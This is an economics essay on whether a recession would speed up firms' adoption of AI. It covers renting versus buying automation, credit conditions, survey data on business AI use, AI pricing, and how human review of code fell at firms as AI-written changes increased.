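A weakness in applying Tasci's argument to AI is that the argument requires adaptation to be costly. A firm has no reason to wait for a recession to make a cheap change, so the easier AI is to install, the less the timing should depend on the economy.

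*The Reverse Big Push* gives a different reason why a slump could favour AI. In this model, Banerjee and Wang (2026) consider firms such as law offices and design studios that already use AI and must decide how many specialists to keep. Clients pay more for work that a full team has done, so the firm spends less on AI for each dollar of sales. But the firm has to pay the team's salaries even when there is little work, whereas it pays for AI only when it uses it. In simplified form, the firm keeps its team if

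(*h* − *a*)*M* > *S*

*M* is the firm's yearly sales, and *S* is the pay the firm saves by cutting the team. After paying for AI, the firm has a share *h* of its sales left with a full team and a share *a* with a reduced one.

Suppose a studio keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales with its full team and 75 cents if it automates and employs fewer people, and that the cuts would save $150,000 a year. The two choices are equally profitable when annual sales are $1 million. At sales of $1.2 million, the studio keeps an extra $180,000 with the full team, which is more than the $150,000 it would save by automating. If a recession reduces sales to $800,000, the extra amount falls to $120,000 and automating becomes more profitable.

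Renting AI reverses the usual effect of weak demand on automation. A firm that rents AI can pay less for it when orders fall, so its staff are the expense that is harder to cut.

Banerjee and Wang also show how automation could deepen a slump. Workers spend much of their pay at local businesses, while AI fees go to a distant supplier. Each firm that cuts its team therefore reduces other firms' sales, which may push those firms below their own threshold. Under some conditions, every firm would earn more if all of them kept their teams, but none could profitably rebuild a team alone. Lower wages would make teams cheaper to keep but would also reduce workers' spending.

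The result depends on treating the team as a fixed cost, but many firms can respond to a slump by laying off two people out of ten and hiring again later, without giving their work to AI. Banerjee and Wang's theory describes what firms could do, so it needs evidence from a real downturn.

### A robot and a subscription when credit tightens

The next recession could begin with expensive credit, because American inflation was rising in autumn 2026. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reports that many Fed policymakers had signalled support for higher interest rates. Tight credit should slow the adoption of rented AI less than it slows the purchase of machines.

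Suppose a firm has $50,000 in spare cash and wants to automate work that costs it $100,000 a year. It can buy a robot for $300,000 that lasts five years, or spend $40,000 reorganising the work and then subscribe to an AI service for $60,000 a year. A bank will normally lend 90% of the robot's price at 6% interest, but when credit tightens it will lend only 60%, at 12%.

| | Robot, normal credit | Robot, tight credit | AI subscription |
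|---|---|---|---|
| Cash needed at the start | $30,000 | $120,000 | $40,000 |
| Yearly payments for five years | $64,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Yearly saving after payments | $36,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Can the firm afford it? | Yes | No | Yes |

When credit is tight, the robot would still be profitable because it would save $250,000 over five years, but the firm cannot raise the $120,000 it needs upfront. Tight credit does not affect the subscription.

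Renting also makes mistakes cheaper. If the firm buys the robot in normal times and orders then halve, the automated work is worth only $50,000 a year, but the loan still costs $64,000. If the firm rents AI instead and the fee depends on use, the fee falls to $30,000 and the firm still saves $20,000. The firm can also cancel, so uncertainty is a weaker reason to delay than it was for the equipment in Bernanke's argument.

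But the firm cannot recover the $40,000 it has spent on reorganising. If the recession cuts its spare cash to $30,000, it can't afford the subscription either. Severance pay would increase the cash it needs upfront.

### Office work and the time it takes to change

Earlier automation mostly replaced tasks that follow explicit rules. Barr points out that AI learns from examples, so it can do complicated tasks that nobody knows how to write down as rules. Many more office jobs are therefore exposed than in past recessions. This makes a large effect possible but also harder to predict from history, because past recessions provide little evidence of how firms treat lawyers or analysts when a machine can do part of their job.

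Firms also need time to make good use of AI. Barr compares AI with electricity, which brought its full productivity gains only after manufacturers had redesigned their factories over decades. In manufacturing, productivity often falls after a firm adopts new technology before it rises, and a firm in a recession may not survive the initial fall.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company with almost ideal conditions for AI. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, and its managers strongly encouraged developers to use them. Developers produced about 12% more code changes when they first started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. The company still took ten months to double its output per developer. In its older software, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

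Ten months would fit within a long recession such as the one of 2007–09, which lasted 18 months. A law firm or hospital with old computer systems would probably take longer, so much of its reorganisation might happen during the recovery.

Barr also attributes part of America's recent productivity growth to labour-saving investment that firms made when workers were hard to find after the pandemic. If he is right, a recession would remove that motive by making workers easier to find.

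### Would an AI bust make AI cheaper?

A fall in AI investment could raise or lower AI prices. In the invented example, halving the $60,000 AI fee raises the firm's yearly saving from $40,000 to $70,000, while doubling the fee to $120,000 turns the saving into a loss of $20,000.

Technology analyst Benedict Evans, cited by NPR, warns that competition between similar models could leave their makers with little profit. Lower prices would then help cause the bust. Prices could also stay low afterwards, because a company has already paid to train its existing models and makes money on any sale priced above the cost of running them.

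But a company can sell AI below its running costs only while investors cover the losses. If they stop, it has to raise prices or close. Barr said in a November speech that much depends on whether AI companies keep competing, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). With enough competition, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity". Otherwise a few companies could take most of the market, and a bust that bankrupted their rivals would make that more likely.

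Existing models would probably get cheaper first, while the loss of funding slowed work on better ones. That would encourage firms to automate tasks AI can already do well, but not those that need a more capable model.

### How many businesses use AI?

The Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the official figures, the share of businesses with employees that had recently used AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 and 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November. Larger firms use AI more. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculates from the same survey that about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees were using it by October.

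Some estimates are much higher because they measure something else. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) explains that this figure comes from companies whose payments go through the financial firm Ramp. These companies are not a representative sample of American businesses.

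Even the Census figure can exaggerate how much firms have automated, because a firm that drafts a few emails with AI counts the same as one that has automated its customer service. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data from late 2025 and early 2026, found that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer parts of the business, such as sales.

So far firms report little effect on jobs. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) summarises answers to a Census question from the winter of 2025–26. Of the firms asked, 2.0% said AI had reduced their employment over the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and the rest reported no change. Barr also sees little displacement overall, but thinks AI may already be replacing younger workers in some sectors.

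*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. On average, they expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years. If a recession caused that entire cut to happen in one year, AI would account for only a small part of the jobs lost. But the executives answered before the big improvements in AI later in 2026, so they may have underestimated the cut.

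### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. Kent Applied's figures cover only the part of that autumn up to 1 November. They show little change in AI use during October, and the small movements are hard to interpret because the Census Bureau had just reworded its question to comply with a presidential order renaming AI "super intelligence".

A fall in share prices does not directly affect a firm that rents AI, as long as the supplier stays in business and charges the same price. The effect would come later, through higher AI prices, tighter credit or weaker sales. The autumn's events therefore do not yet test either forecast.

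If a recession comes, comparing firms' AI use with their earlier plans will provide a better test of whether it speeds up adoption. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and use in June matched that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In the winter of 2025–26, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and 21.7% were using it in late June. If use in a recession rose well above earlier plans, that would be good evidence of a speed-up. The German survey of investment during COVID-19 made the same kind of comparison and found that firms had fallen short of their plans.

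### What happened to code review

The software company that He and colleagues studied is also the best-documented case of what happens to checks when a firm adopts AI under pressure. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told developers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed within a year. The study covers 802 developers and about 196,000 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

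The average developer at one company produced 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of this increase, since developers who used it heavily were often productive already, and output rose across the whole company in early 2026. One estimate is that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.1.

The typical change grew from 35 lines of code to 61, so the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the company's total number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, which doubled the number of changes per reviewer.

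| Share of code changes | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, developers did not later reverse, or *revert*, a larger share of changes. They were also no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

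However, the revert rate can stay steady while more defects go unnoticed. Suppose 3% of changes have a serious defect, and people notice and revert two-thirds of these. The revert rate is 2%, and 1% of changes have an unnoticed defect. If the share with a defect doubles to 6%, but people notice only a third because fewer of them read the code, the revert rate is still 2%, while 4% of changes now have an unnoticed defect.

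Developers may also repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. A security hole may stay hidden for years, and code that works today can be hard to modify later. The researchers had no data on defects, service failures or how easy the code was to maintain. Even if the revert rate stayed constant, tripling the number of changes would triple the number of bad ones that reach customers before anyone reverts them.

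Automating review doesn't necessarily make it less careful, since a program can check every line without getting tired and may find some defects that people miss. But researchers have only begun to evaluate such tools, according to He and colleagues, so the company replaced a familiar check with one whose quality is less certain. The company also had little to lose from a slower rollout, since delaying a new feature by a week rarely does much harm.

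A larger study suggests that the change is not limited to one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable use of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with detectable use. Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes that used AI and by 54% for the others. Part of that fall may only mean that changes have become longer, because a reviewer who makes three comments on every change will make fewer per line on longer ones.

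### Checks when a firm is cutting costs

Neither study shows how firms change their checks in a recession. The company that He and colleagues studied was trying to produce more, not to save money, and neither study measures cuts to testing or compliance staff. Other companies had more workplace injuries when they were short of cash, which is a reason to expect some firms to cut software checks too.

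AI could also overload reviewers without anyone deciding to weaken a check. Without AI, a firm that lays off developers in a recession also produces less code, so those who remain don't have more to review. With AI, it can keep producing the same amount. Suppose 100 developers produce and review 2,000 changes a month, or 20 reviews each. If the firm lays off 30 of them and uses AI to maintain its output, the other 70 have about 29 each. If it instead kept all 100 and had fewer features to build, they would have time to review code more carefully.
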